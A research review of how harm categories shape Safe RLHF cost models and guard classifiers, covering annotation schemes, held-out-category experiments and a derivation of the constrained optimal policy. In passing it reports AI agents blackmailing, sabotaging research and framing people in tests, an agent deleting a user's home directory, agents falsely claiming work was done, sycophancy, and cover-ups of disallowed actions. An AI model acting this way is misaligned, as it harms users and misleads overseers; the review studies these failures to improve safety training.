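Better training and stricter limits don't change what counts as harm, so ruinous but lawful pension advice can still pass as safe. Several groups of researchers have tried to change the definition of harm, some by letting annotators add categories and others by dropping categories and teaching a model reasons instead. They worked on guard models (classifiers that judge whether a prompt or response is unsafe) or commercial chat models, so it isn't obvious what their results mean for a cost model.

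### An "Other" option for annotators

The smallest change is to let annotators mark an answer unsafe when they can't find a category for it. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) did this for a dataset of 34,248 examples that Nvidia built for training guard models. Annotators had 12 core categories, broadly similar to those in BeaverTails. If a text was toxic but fit none of them, they chose "Other" and described the hazard. Under this rule, an annotator decides whether a text is harmful before deciding what to call it, whereas in BeaverTails an answer is unsafe only if it falls under a category.

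The researchers later sorted the descriptions into nine new categories: illegal activity, unethical conduct, unauthorized advice, political misinformation, fraud, copyright violations, high-risk government decisions, malware and manipulation. Unauthorized advice could cover the pension example. But most of the nine already appear in some form in BeaverTails or PKU-SafeRLHF, and few examples fall under them. This may be because Ghosh and colleagues took the prompts from four existing collections, which consist largely of attempts to draw out familiar kinds of harm.

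To test whether the new categories helped, the researchers trained guard models on the same examples with the same safe and unsafe labels. One version received only the core categories, with every other harm grouped under "Other", and another received the expanded list. The table gives their average F1 on four tests. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms.

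| Training data | Core categories | Expanded categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Original data plus 5,200 example refusals | 0.813 | 0.808 |

The expanded list gave a small advantage, which disappeared once the training data included more refusals. Without the extra refusals, F1 rose from 0.789 to 0.847 on XSTest, the test with misleadingly alarming words, but fell from 0.789 to 0.759 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark.

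This comparison provides little evidence about the value of the "Other" option, because both versions learned that "Other" harms are unsafe and differed only in whether those harms had names. A more relevant comparison for Safe RLHF would include a guard model trained on data from annotators who lacked that option and marked the same examples safe, but Ghosh and colleagues didn't run that experiment.

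Annotators could also choose "Needs Caution" when they were unsure. This was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-annotated examples, about 13%. The researchers counted these examples as safe in all the reported experiments. If an unfamiliar harm leaves annotators unsure, the classifier can therefore learn to treat similar text as safe.

### Categories from users' complaints

Annotators can only report harms in the texts they read. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for harms in what users write about AI. From 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, they used a language model to select about 575,000 that described AI harms or worries. The model extracted short concepts from these posts, such as leaked passwords for software services, and merged similar ones. It then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories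 with 47 subcategories, without an existing list as a guide.

The researchers compared the Reddit list with an expert list of 24 kinds of AI risk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Reddit list fully covered 13 of them, partly covered eight and missed three. The three it missed were abstract or concerned society as a whole, such as the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems.

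The Reddit list also contained harms that the MIT list lacks:

- unfair pay algorithms for gig workers
- the use of people's data for training without their consent
- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI too early
- grief when a company discontinues or changes an AI companion

About 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total, described this kind of grief. They peaked in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew a model that many users had grown attached to. Rowe and colleagues could see the effect within days, while an expert list can take months or years to revise.

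Some subcategories cover harms missing from the Safe RLHF lists. One covers addiction to AI, dependency and over-reliance. Others concern agents. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory, and another was repeatedly told that a system was fully set up when it wasn't. Annotators who judge a single written answer would struggle to spot either of these agent failures.

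Many of the other complaints can't be used as training examples for a cost model because they aren't about a model's answers. The list includes unexpected bills, wrongful account bans and unfair hiring software, none of which a better-worded response would prevent. Even grief over a lost companion comes mainly from a company's decision to withdraw a product.

People also report only the harms they notice. Someone who enjoyed hearing that their business plan was brilliant, or who believed a false account of an election, does not yet know there is anything to report. The model extracted "sycophancy and excessive agreement" as a concept from the posts, but none of the 47 subcategories is named for it.

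The data are also noisy. In a manual check of 50 selected posts, only 70% were about AI harm. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the list is better as a source of candidate harms than as a measure of how common they are.

### Categories supplied when the classifier runs

If a classifier has a fixed set of outputs, developers must retrain it to add a category. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a classifier that takes the categories as part of its input. The model, from Fastino Labs, has 0.3 billion parameters, while the guard models the paper compares it with have 7 to 27 billion.

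GLiGuard receives the name of a task, a set of candidate labels and the text to judge, all as one sequence. A marker precedes each label. The network reads the whole sequence in both directions, so its internal state at each marker, eᵢ, reflects the label, the other labels and the text. A small network ψ turns each state into a score, which becomes a probability:

sᵢ = ψ(eᵢ), pᵢ = σ(sᵢ).

The model assigns a harm category when its probability is at least 0.5. Because the same ψ scores every label, a developer could in principle enter the label "encourages emotional dependence" and get a probability for it without retraining. The researchers also randomly dropped each label with 15% probability during training so that the model would learn to work with incomplete lists.

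However, they tested GLiGuard only on the tasks and 14 harm categories it had seen in training, and left other lists to future work. On these familiar harms it did well for its size, with an F1 of 84.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, the best of seven guard models, and 81.1% on BeaverTails, the third best. Both scores rose slightly, to 84.9% and 82.0%, when the verdict ignored the 14 categories and used only the general judgment of safe or unsafe.

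GLiGuard also made mistakes that would matter for unlisted harms. It flagged a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hateful, and it missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute many of its false alarms to surface wording, and Pandit and colleagues reported the same weakness in Safe RLHF's cost model.

Larger guard models that generate text can read a policy in their prompt. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with four categories defined only after training. For each category, they wrote rules for what was allowed and generated prompts that followed or broke them. They compared a guard model trained only on safety data with one also trained on *topic following*. In that task, a model reads detailed instructions for a conversation and decides whether the user's next message stays within them.

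| New category | F1, safety data only | F1, with topic following |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Explicit image requests | 0.699 | 0.772 |

Practice in applying one kind of written rule apparently helped in applying another. The financial category is especially relevant because one of its example violations, telling someone to put all their money into the cryptocurrency Dogecoin, is lawful but dangerous advice of the kind that both Safe RLHF lists tend to miss.

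The categories weren't entirely new, though, since unauthorized advice was already among the nine that Ghosh and colleagues had added to their list. The test also used synthetic prompts, not real conversations. And someone still had to think of each category and define it.

Such definitions may not affect a guard model's performance much either. When the researchers added detailed rules to the 12 core categories, average F1 changed from 0.787 to 0.793 on the original data, and from 0.813 to 0.812 with the added refusals. They suspect that the underlying model could already identify the hazards from their names. If so, a carefully worded exception might have little effect.

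### Written rules as rewards

A written policy can also guide the training of the chat model itself. OpenAI did this in 2024 with *rule-based rewards*, which break a policy into clauses and use them to give the model detailed feedback. A policy on self-harm, for example, might have separate clauses for showing concern, withholding methods and suggesting where to find help. A response that met two clauses could then score higher than one that met none.

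OpenAI used a later method, *safe-completion* training, for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category with its own written policy. To create training examples, a model answers prompts that include the relevant policy. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompts and train on the answers and the reasoning behind them, so the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

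Reinforcement learning follows. One grader scores how well a response complies with the policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness on the same scale. The reward is their product:

r = h · s.

Under safe-completion, a response with s = 0 receives no reward, however helpful it is. Under Safe RLHF's R − λC, a very helpful response can still score well despite a high harm term C if λ is small. Safe-completion also allows intermediate safety scores, which Safe RLHF's safety labels do not. Suppose a detailed answer about lock-picking scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives the overview a reward of 0.60 and the detailed answer 0.36.

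The helpfulness score includes whether a response supports the user's "underlying well-being and goals", which could in principle count against flattery. The policy on illegal activity also became broader, shifting its focus from whether a user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would make harm materially easier. Like Pandit and colleagues' rule on malicious use, the new version can cover crimes that nobody listed.

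Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, of which 67% concerned illegal activity, 14% hate, 10% sensitive information and 9% sexual content. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained with safe-completion. The safe-completion model was as safe or safer in most categories. The largest gains were on hateful requests with clear malicious intent and on *dual-use* requests about illegal activity, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, although the researchers think these extra failures were less severe.

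They also compared two released models, GPT-5 Thinking and o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. GPT-5 Thinking was safer in all four categories, with safety scores 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the training method.

Human reviewers then judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The reviewers could object to harms that the policy had missed, which makes this a stronger test than the policy-based grades. But every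 prompt concerned an area that the policy covered, so the result isn't evidence about flattery or emotional dependence.

OpenAI also had a grader that might have found unlisted harms. It wasn't given the policy, but identified the main kind of harm in a response and rated its severity on a four-point scale. Yuan and colleagues report its ratings only for responses that the policy-based grader had already marked unsafe, so the study doesn't show how often responses that followed the policy were harmful in some other way.

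### Teaching reasons instead of cases

The largest departure from a list is to teach a model why some actions are wrong and hope that it applies the reasons to new cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In their tests, a model working as an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

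The researchers first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. They then tried versions in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. In another dataset, a user faced the dilemma instead, and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
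| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice dataset achieved the same result as the largest set of similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The advice-trained model also performed best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behavior. Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in audits of other situations.

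In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, close to where it started, so conversations about ethics were evidently not enough unless the advice in them was good.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, which together reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises. The requests stayed the same and the tools did not help with them, but the model misbehaved substantially less as an agent. This suggests that some gaps come from the form of the training data, as with the translation requests that Chu and colleagues studied,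 and that varying the form can help close them.

The researchers think Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training had hardly covered agents, so it relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In Safe RLHF terms, this resembles a harm annotators never saw rather than one they repeatedly labeled safe. The experiments also concern an AI's own conduct, not, for instance, the quality of its financial advice.

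Anthropic's later experience is another reason for caution. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic increasingly needs to study the inner workings of its models to understand misaligned behavior, catch it as it happens and anticipate how training will shape alignment. Lindsey mentions unwanted behavior by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up actions that weren't allowed. In the May experiments, reasons carried over further than cases did, but that does not show that they carry over to every harm a list omits.

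### The case for keeping a list

The main advantage of a list is that annotators can apply it consistently, as the BeaverTails researchers found. Annotators have agreed less often under looser schemes. Agreement in *AEGIS2.0* was about 74%, compared with 82% on the BeaverTails safety label, although the *AEGIS2.0* annotators had more labels to choose from. In Rowe and colleagues' study, two researchers who checked the categories assigned to Reddit posts agreed on 72% of the posts.

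A list also makes individual decisions easier to check, because an outsider can compare an answer with the definition of a category and dispute the label. Ghosh and colleagues add that a deployed guard model usually needs a category so that users can see why it blocked a request. Checking whether a model has absorbed a set of reasons is much harder. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might learn to recite its constitution without acting on it.

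Finally, results are easier to compare when the definition of harm stays the same. If developers add flattery to their list between two rounds of training, the share of answers labeled unsafe could rise even if the model flatters users less than before, because annotators have started to count flattery.

Fixed labels also have problems. Zaratiana and colleagues found that one benchmark labels "Are you doing well today?" as unsafe, apparently because the annotators judged the whole conversation it came from. Lists already differ so much between projects that the projects' results are often hard to compare.

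These advantages matter more for measuring harm than for training against it. Developers could keep reporting results on a stable list of 14 or 19 categories while training the cost model on a broader definition. They would lose some agreement among annotators but could still track progress on familiar harms.

### Which remedies could supply the cost

An "Other" option would be the easiest remedy to add to Safe RLHF, because the cost loss would not have to change. If an annotator marked a flattering answer as an "Other" harm, the answer's sign s would change from −1 to +1, and training would push its cost up instead of down.

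The rankings would improve too. In the earlier example of a hopeless business plan, both the flattering answer and the vulgar one would count as unsafe, so annotators could rank them by their likely consequences. Developers also wouldn't have to count doubtful answers as safe, since they could leave them out of the sign terms and still use them in the comparisons.

Annotators would also need to see examples of the missing harms, which users' complaints could help provide. Developers could generate prompts about emotional dependence or false reports by agents, as PKU-SafeRLHF did for its own categories, although showing either harm would require longer conversations than that dataset's format allows.

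A guard model could supply the cost directly. When GLiGuard chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", the probability it gives to "unsafe" is

p = σ( s_unsafe − s_safe ),

so the difference between the two scores is already a cost with its border at zero. The evidence on using plain classifiers in this way is mixed, since Dai and colleagues got poor results and Pandit and colleagues got good ones. A policy trained against GLiGuard might also learn to exploit its sensitivity to wording.

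Developers could turn OpenAI's safety score into a cost by subtracting it from a minimum acceptable score. With a minimum of 0.8, a response that scored 0.5 would have a cost of +0.3, and one that scored 1 would have a cost of −0.2. Developers could also instruct the grader to look for any serious harm outside the policy, much as OpenAI's severity grader judged harm without a policy. Grading every response with a large model during training would be slow, but developers could use the large model's judgments to label data for a smaller cost model.

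Teaching a model why things are harmful doesn't produce a score. Developers could teach these reasons to the starting model. Because that model is also the reference model, the KL penalty would then discourage the policy from drifting away from what it had learned. They could also train the language model underneath the cost model on explanations of why things are harmful before fitting it to the annotators' labels. The labels would still matter either way, because every flattering answer marked safe would train the cost model to ignore those explanations.

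## Whether safety learned on some harms carries over to others

Fixing a harm list is less urgent if safety training on the listed harms carries over to unlisted ones. Evidence from inside language models is mixed. Orgad and colleagues found weights that several kinds of harmful answer share, while Park and colleagues found signals specific to particular harms. Researchers test carryover more directly by removing a harm category from the training data, training a model on the rest, and measuring how it handles the removed category, called the *held-out category*.

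Safety can carry over to unlisted harms in three ways. A classifier may flag an unlisted harm as unsafe, it may identify the harm as outside its listed categories, and a chat model may avoid producing the harm. Each can happen without the others. For example, a cost model might give ruinous pension advice a high cost, but its single-number output can't show that the advice fits no listed category. A chat model that has learned to refuse burglary plans might also refuse to write fake election news, even if the cost model would have scored that news as safe.

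### Flagging harms that were missing from training

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested whether a guard model flags harms it never saw in training. Their model classifies a user's prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that justify the decision. They trained a small version, with 86 million parameters, on WildGuardMix, a dataset that labels every unsafe prompt with a topic. They then picked four topics at random, deleted all training examples on those topics, and trained the model again.

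They report the results as F1 scores. Because only unsafe prompts have topics, a topic's test set should contain no safe prompts that the model could flag by mistake. F1 then depends only on r, the share of harmful prompts that the model catches:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r).

The last two columns of the table use this formula to convert the scores.

| Topic | F1, full training | F1, topic deleted | Caught, full training | Caught, topic deleted |
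|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |

Deleting a topic made almost no difference in three of the four cases. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the model learns general signs of unsafe behavior instead of memorizing each topic's vocabulary. They call the copyright score reasonable for an unseen topic, but an F1 of 62.2 means the model missed more than half of the violations.

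Their other experiments give mixed evidence on how much the model relies on vocabulary. With full training, it wrongly flagged only 5.6% of the benign prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently, so it evidently considers context to some extent. But when the researchers masked the three words that the model considered most unsafe in each prompt, its F1 fell from 87.1 to 77.0 on WildGuardMix and from 83.6 to 46.9 on AEGIS2.0. Masking a word like "kill" can remove what made the prompt harmful, so this drop doesn't prove that the model only spots keywords. Still, words such as "steal" and "hack" occur in many topics, so a model could recognize some prompts about fraud from vocabulary it learned in prompts about cyberattacks.

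*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) presents Roblox Guard 1.0, a model that takes a list of harm categories as input along with the text it judges. Some test datasets contain categories that the model was not explicitly trained on, but the list names them, so these tests don't cover harms that nobody anticipated. These datasets also contain new prompt styles and response formats, which makes the effect of a new category hard to isolate.

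### Recognizing that a harm is off the list

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, trained a guard model to detect harms that its list of categories doesn't cover. The model judges text and images using a list of 11 harm categories with 28 subcategories, which is included in its prompt. During training on about 87,000 examples, the researchers randomly removed categories from this list. If the right category was missing, the model had to flag the harm as outside the list and propose a name for it.

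For each unsafe example, the model earned 0.5 points for correctly judging whether the harm was on the list, and up to 0.5 more for identifying the category. When the harm was off the list, these extra points depended on how close the proposed name was in meaning to a set of synonyms for the real one:

name reward = max( (m − 0.7)/0.6, (a − 0.6)/0.8, 0 ).

Here m is the highest similarity to any synonym and a is the average similarity. A name with m = 0.85 and a = 0.70 would receive 0.25, half the maximum.

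To test the model, Yu and colleagues randomly removed half the categories from each of several lists. The table gives F1 scores for recognizing whether a harm was on the shortened list.

| List | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | ProGuard, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 31.8 | 35.7 | 63.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation benchmark | 27.5 | 33.9 | 67.9 |
| ProGuard's own list, text only | 17.1 | 31.7 | 56.9 |
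| BeaverTails-V, text with images | 43.2 | 51.1 | 63.1 |

The two general-purpose models, from Google and OpenAI, tended to force unsafe content into one of the remaining categories. Yu and colleagues consider ProGuard's scores a clear improvement but say the task is still very difficult.

Those scores may be less impressive than they look. If half of the unsafe examples belonged to removed categories, and F1 measured how well a model found them, a model that always answered "off the list" would score about 67, close to ProGuard's best result. The removed categories' true share could be higher or lower, since some categories are more common than others.

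Naming the missing harm was even harder. On a scale from 0 to 100, ProGuard's average reward for names ranged from 6 to 33 across seven test sets. Gemini's ranged from 4 to 36, and GPT-4o mini's stayed below 9.

This experiment removed categories from the list in the prompt, but ProGuard had already been trained on examples of these harms, all labeled unsafe. The results therefore show only that it can sometimes notice when a harm it was trained on is missing from the list, not that it would recognize a kind of harm absent from its training.

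The original Safe RLHF labels have no equivalent of "unsafe but off the list". Developers could still use a model like ProGuard to search the responses labeled safe and send suspicious ones to human reviewers. Even at ProGuard's current accuracy, this search could help them find gaps in a list.

### Refusing requests of an unseen kind

The most informative experiment on whether models can avoid producing harms absent from their safety training is in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, to be helpful without any safety training. The resulting model gave harmful responses to 92.1% of 240 HarmBench prompts, so its later refusals had to come from the researchers' own safety training.

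For that training, the researchers used four short constitutions, based on consequentialism, deontology (duty-based ethics), virtue ethics, and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans. A much larger model criticized harmful answers and rewrote them to follow one of the constitutions. The researchers then fine-tuned the helpful model on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

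The 500 safety examples for the *broad* models covered many kinds of harm, while the 500 for the *narrow* models covered only one, either harassment or illegal activity. The held-out category was chemical and biological harm for the models trained on harassment, and misinformation for those trained on illegal activity. The language models Claude and Gemini checked 700 candidate prompts about harassment and 700 about illegal activity for overlap with the corresponding held-out category. They found two overlapping harassment prompts, which the researchers removed, and none about illegal activity.

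Each model answered every test prompt five times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers in the two held-out categories.

| Constitution | Chemical and biological, broad training | Chemical and biological, harassment only | Misinformation, broad training | Misinformation, illegal activity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8.6 | 44.3 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
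| Subordinate to humans | 10.5 | 44.3 | 24.1 | 28.9 |
| Consequentialist | 13.8 | 31.9 | 5.2 | 24.4 |
| Deontological | 7.6 | 36.7 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| No safety training | 97.6 | 97.6 | 90.7 | 90.7 |

Safety learned on one category of harm carried over to others, though only partly. Training models to refuse harassment cut the rate of harmful answers about chemical and biological threats from 97.6% to an average of 39%, about two thirds of the reduction that broad training achieved. Training on illegal activity reduced harmful answers about misinformation by about 86% as much as broad training did. The harassment-trained models were still over six times as likely to give a harmful answer about chemical and biological threats as about harassment, where the rate was 6%.

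Del Pinal and colleagues call this *emergent alignment*, the reverse of emergent misalignment. To explain it, they hypothesize that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning brings out one of them. To test this, they asked the models whether they agreed with various ethical statements. After training on harassment alone, the deontological model agreed with 96% of statements typical of deontology and 35% of utilitarian ones. The consequentialist model agreed with 32% and 84%, respectively. Training on one kind of request had therefore affected the general moral views the models expressed.

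This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that ethical reasons carry over well. But every version in this experiment used a constitution, so there is no comparison with plain refusals, and the reasons may have contributed little to the fall in harmful answers.

Del Pinal and colleagues also argue that results on familiar harms poorly predict results on unfamiliar ones. With broad training, three of the constitutions were about equally good at preventing misinformation. When misinformation was held out of training, the consequentialist model did worse than the other two. Such differences are less certain than the large drop from the untrained model, because the misinformation test has only 54 prompts and the significance tests treat five answers to the same prompt as independent.

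HarmBench also contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The 500 helpful training examples make such blanket refusal unlikely, but the harm rates don't measure how many reasonable requests the narrow models refused.

### Uneven safety across categories

Safety learned on some harms may not carry over to others. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models and examined how scores varied across 215 categories within those tests. They reasoned that a model that had learned a general principle of safety should score similarly on related categories, but the scores often differed. For example, xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 out of 100 in two categories of one safety test but below 70 in three others.

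The researchers calculated the gap between the best and worst categories for each model and test. The gap averaged 47.0 points in tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training. They compare this pattern to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too specifically and does poorly on new ones. They think current training teaches models to refuse familiar kinds of requests but not to understand risk.

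The figures don't establish that explanation. Deniz and colleagues tested finished models from many developers and held out no category, so nobody can tell which harms a given model had seen in training. The scores could also be uneven because some harms are harder to recognize than others. In the jailbreak tests, the categories include different methods of attack, so the 47-point gap reflects more than differences between kinds of harm. The average gap was only 16.8 points in the tests of ordinary safety, which cover subjects such as misinformation and harmful language.

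*Poly-Guard* (2025) reports a similar pattern in guard models. Attackers almost never got prompts in the most serious categories past the guard model WildGuard, but succeeded noticeably more often with milder risks. The paper suggests that this happens because severe harms have clearer meanings and because developers train less on less regulated risks. Only the second explanation, less training, would suggest that safety fails to carry over, and neither set of results is enough to tell the two explanations apart.

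### How closely the held-out harms resemble the training harms

A test on a held-out harm is easier if the training data contains a similar harm. WildGuardMix has two topics about misinformation, and Islam and Surdeanu deleted only one of them. Their model was still trained on prompts about causing material harm by spreading misinformation, which may explain why it recognized disinformation campaigns. The data also contains topics similar to fraud, such as cyberattacks, and violence overlaps with hate speech. It contains nothing obviously similar to copyright, the only topic on which the score fell sharply. This pattern fits the idea that carryover depends on resemblance, but four topics are too few to establish a rule.

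Del Pinal and colleagues chose pairs of harms that were far apart in meaning, which makes their test more demanding. Their other results suggest how much this distance matters. Models trained only on illegal activity gave harmful answers to 9% of chemical and biological prompts, compared with 39% for the harassment-trained models and 10% for the broad ones. They had not screened the illegal-activity data for chemical and biological content, so some of it may have overlapped with the test. But the two subjects are also naturally close. For example, one of the chemical and biological prompts is a question about where to buy party drugs.

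Copyright was a problem here too, and Del Pinal and colleagues left it out of their evaluation since even the broad models did badly on it, probably because the training prompts contained few good examples. A request for song lyrics or a chapter of a novel also sounds innocent. In this respect, copyright probably resembles the harms missing from Safe RLHF's list, such as flattery and bad pension advice, more than any other harm in these experiments does.

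Most of the other held-out harms come from suspicious requests, which a model can handle well by refusing. The good results on misinformation are less relevant than they appear because the tests use requests of this kind, for propaganda or false election stories. In the BeaverTails example about January 6, the user asks an honest question and the model invents the answer. A model that learned to refuse every request for propaganda could still make this mistake, because the question gives it no reason to refuse.

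### Deleted, unnamed or labeled safe

Islam and Surdeanu's guard model and Del Pinal and colleagues' chat models had no examples of the held-out harm in their safety training. In Safe RLHF, annotators may have seen examples of an unlisted harm and labeled them safe. Deleting a category is therefore an easier test for a model than labeling its examples safe. If a classifier detects only 45% of copyright violations after training on none, it should detect even fewer after training on copyright violations labeled safe.

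*Llama Guard* (2023) describes a guard model from Meta that is given a list of harm categories in its prompt. For some training examples, the developers removed every category that the text violated and changed the text's label to "safe", to teach the model to judge texts only by the categories in its prompt.

Nearly the same thing happens to an unlisted harm in Safe RLHF, except that Llama Guard receives the list as input and a Safe RLHF cost model does not. Llama Guard can therefore learn that the same text is unsafe under one list and safe under another, while the cost model can only learn that texts containing the unlisted harm are safe.

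*Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) applies a similar idea to chat models by giving them a written description of the harms they may produce. One of its test sets, which permits violence but no other harms, has 100 prompts that involve only violence, 134 that involve only forbidden harms, and 166 that involve both, such as violence with discrimination. Mixed prompts would also help test Safe RLHF, since a single answer can contain both a listed and an unlisted harm.

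The table compares the main designs by the ability they test and by what the model learned about the missing harm.

| Work | Ability tested or trained | What was missing | The harm in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and Surdeanu | Flagging a harmful prompt | Four topics in the training data | Never seen |
| *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model* | Flagging a harm named in the prompt | Some categories in the training data | Not explicitly seen |
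| Yu and colleagues | Recognizing and naming a harm off the list | Half the categories in the prompt | Seen and labeled unsafe |
| Del Pinal and colleagues | Not producing harmful answers | One category in the safety training | Never seen |
| Deniz and colleagues | Mainly not producing harmful answers | Nothing | Unknown |
| *Llama Guard* | Flagging only the harms on the list | Violated categories in the prompt | Seen, and labeled safe when off the list |

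### The missing test of a Safe RLHF cost model

No published study appears to have held out a harm category when training a Safe RLHF cost model and then measured the costs the model assigns to that category. Bosco and Srinivasan held out BeaverTails categories one at a time, but they fitted linear probes to chat models. Chittepu and colleagues tested variants of Safe RLHF on new prompts from HarmBench, but those prompts may not have covered new kinds of harm. Pandit and colleagues sorted their JailbreakBench results by category but did not hold any out.

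BeaverTails would make such a test fairly easy to set up, because it records which categories each answer falls under. Researchers could choose privacy violation, for example, and train three cost models:

- one on the original data
- one without the answers that are unsafe only because they violate privacy
- one that keeps those answers but labels them safe

They could then compare the costs the three models assign to new privacy violations. The difference between the first two models would measure the effect of never seeing the harm, and the difference between the last two would measure the additional effect of the false labels.

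The rankings would also have to change. Ji and colleagues had annotators rank every unsafe answer below every safe one, so the third model would still learn from the original comparisons that privacy violations are worse than safe answers. Annotators would have to rank those answers again under the shorter list, or the researchers would have to drop the comparisons and lose any useful judgments in them.

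Such an experiment would test only whether a cost model can flag a harm. To find out whether a policy avoids the harm, researchers would also have to train a policy against each cost model and count the privacy violations in its answers. A policy might still refuse requests for private information because they resemble other forbidden requests, even if its cost model had learned to score answers that violate privacy as safe.

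## When a tighter constraint makes unlisted harms more likely

Suppose a user asks how to double their pension savings within a year. One answer explains how to defraud an insurer, which is a listed harm. Another tells the user to put everything into one volatile stock, which falls under no category. A third explains that no safe investment grows that fast. If training makes the fraud answer rarer, the other answers must together become more common, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one. The stock tip's share of that increase depends on the answers' scores and on how often the starting model gave each answer.

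### The policy that training aims at

The formula for the best possible policy at a fixed λ follows from a short calculation. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it line by line for a single reward, and putting R − λC in place of that reward gives the version for a constrained model. Take one prompt and choose the probabilities π(y) to maximize

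Σ π(y) · ( R(y) − λ · C(y) ) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

The first sum is the average net score and the second is the KL penalty. A multiplier μ makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − λ · C(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + μ = 0.

Solving for log π(y) and exponentiating gives

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( ( R(x, y) − λ · C(x, y) ) / β ) / Z(x),

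where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one.

Z(x) cancels when one divides the formula for a response u by the formula for another response v:

π(u) / π(v) = π₀(u) / π₀(v) · exp( ( R(u) − R(v) ) / β ) · exp( −λ · ( C(u) − C(v) ) / β ).

Only the last factor contains λ, and it equals one when the two costs are equal. If the cost model gives the stock tip and the honest explanation the same cost, no value of λ changes the odds between them. The constraint makes fraud rarer but does not affect which of the other two answers replaces it.

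GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove the matching result for rewards: responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, however strong the KL penalty is. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, under idealized learning dynamics the log odds between two outcomes change in proportion to the difference in their rewards, so the odds between outcomes with equal rewards should also stay the same during training.

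### When an unlisted harm grows

To see how a single response u changes, take the logarithm of its probability and differentiate with respect to λ. The cost term contributes −C(u)/β. The normalizing term, −log Z(x), contributes the policy's average cost on that prompt divided by β. Together they give

d log π(u) / dλ = ( E[C] − C(u) ) / β.

As λ rises, a response therefore becomes more likely if and only if its learned cost is below the average cost of the policy's answers to the same prompt. The sign of the cost doesn't determine this. An unlisted harm with a cost of +0.2 becomes more likely if the average is +0.5, and one with a cost of −2 becomes less likely if the average is −3.

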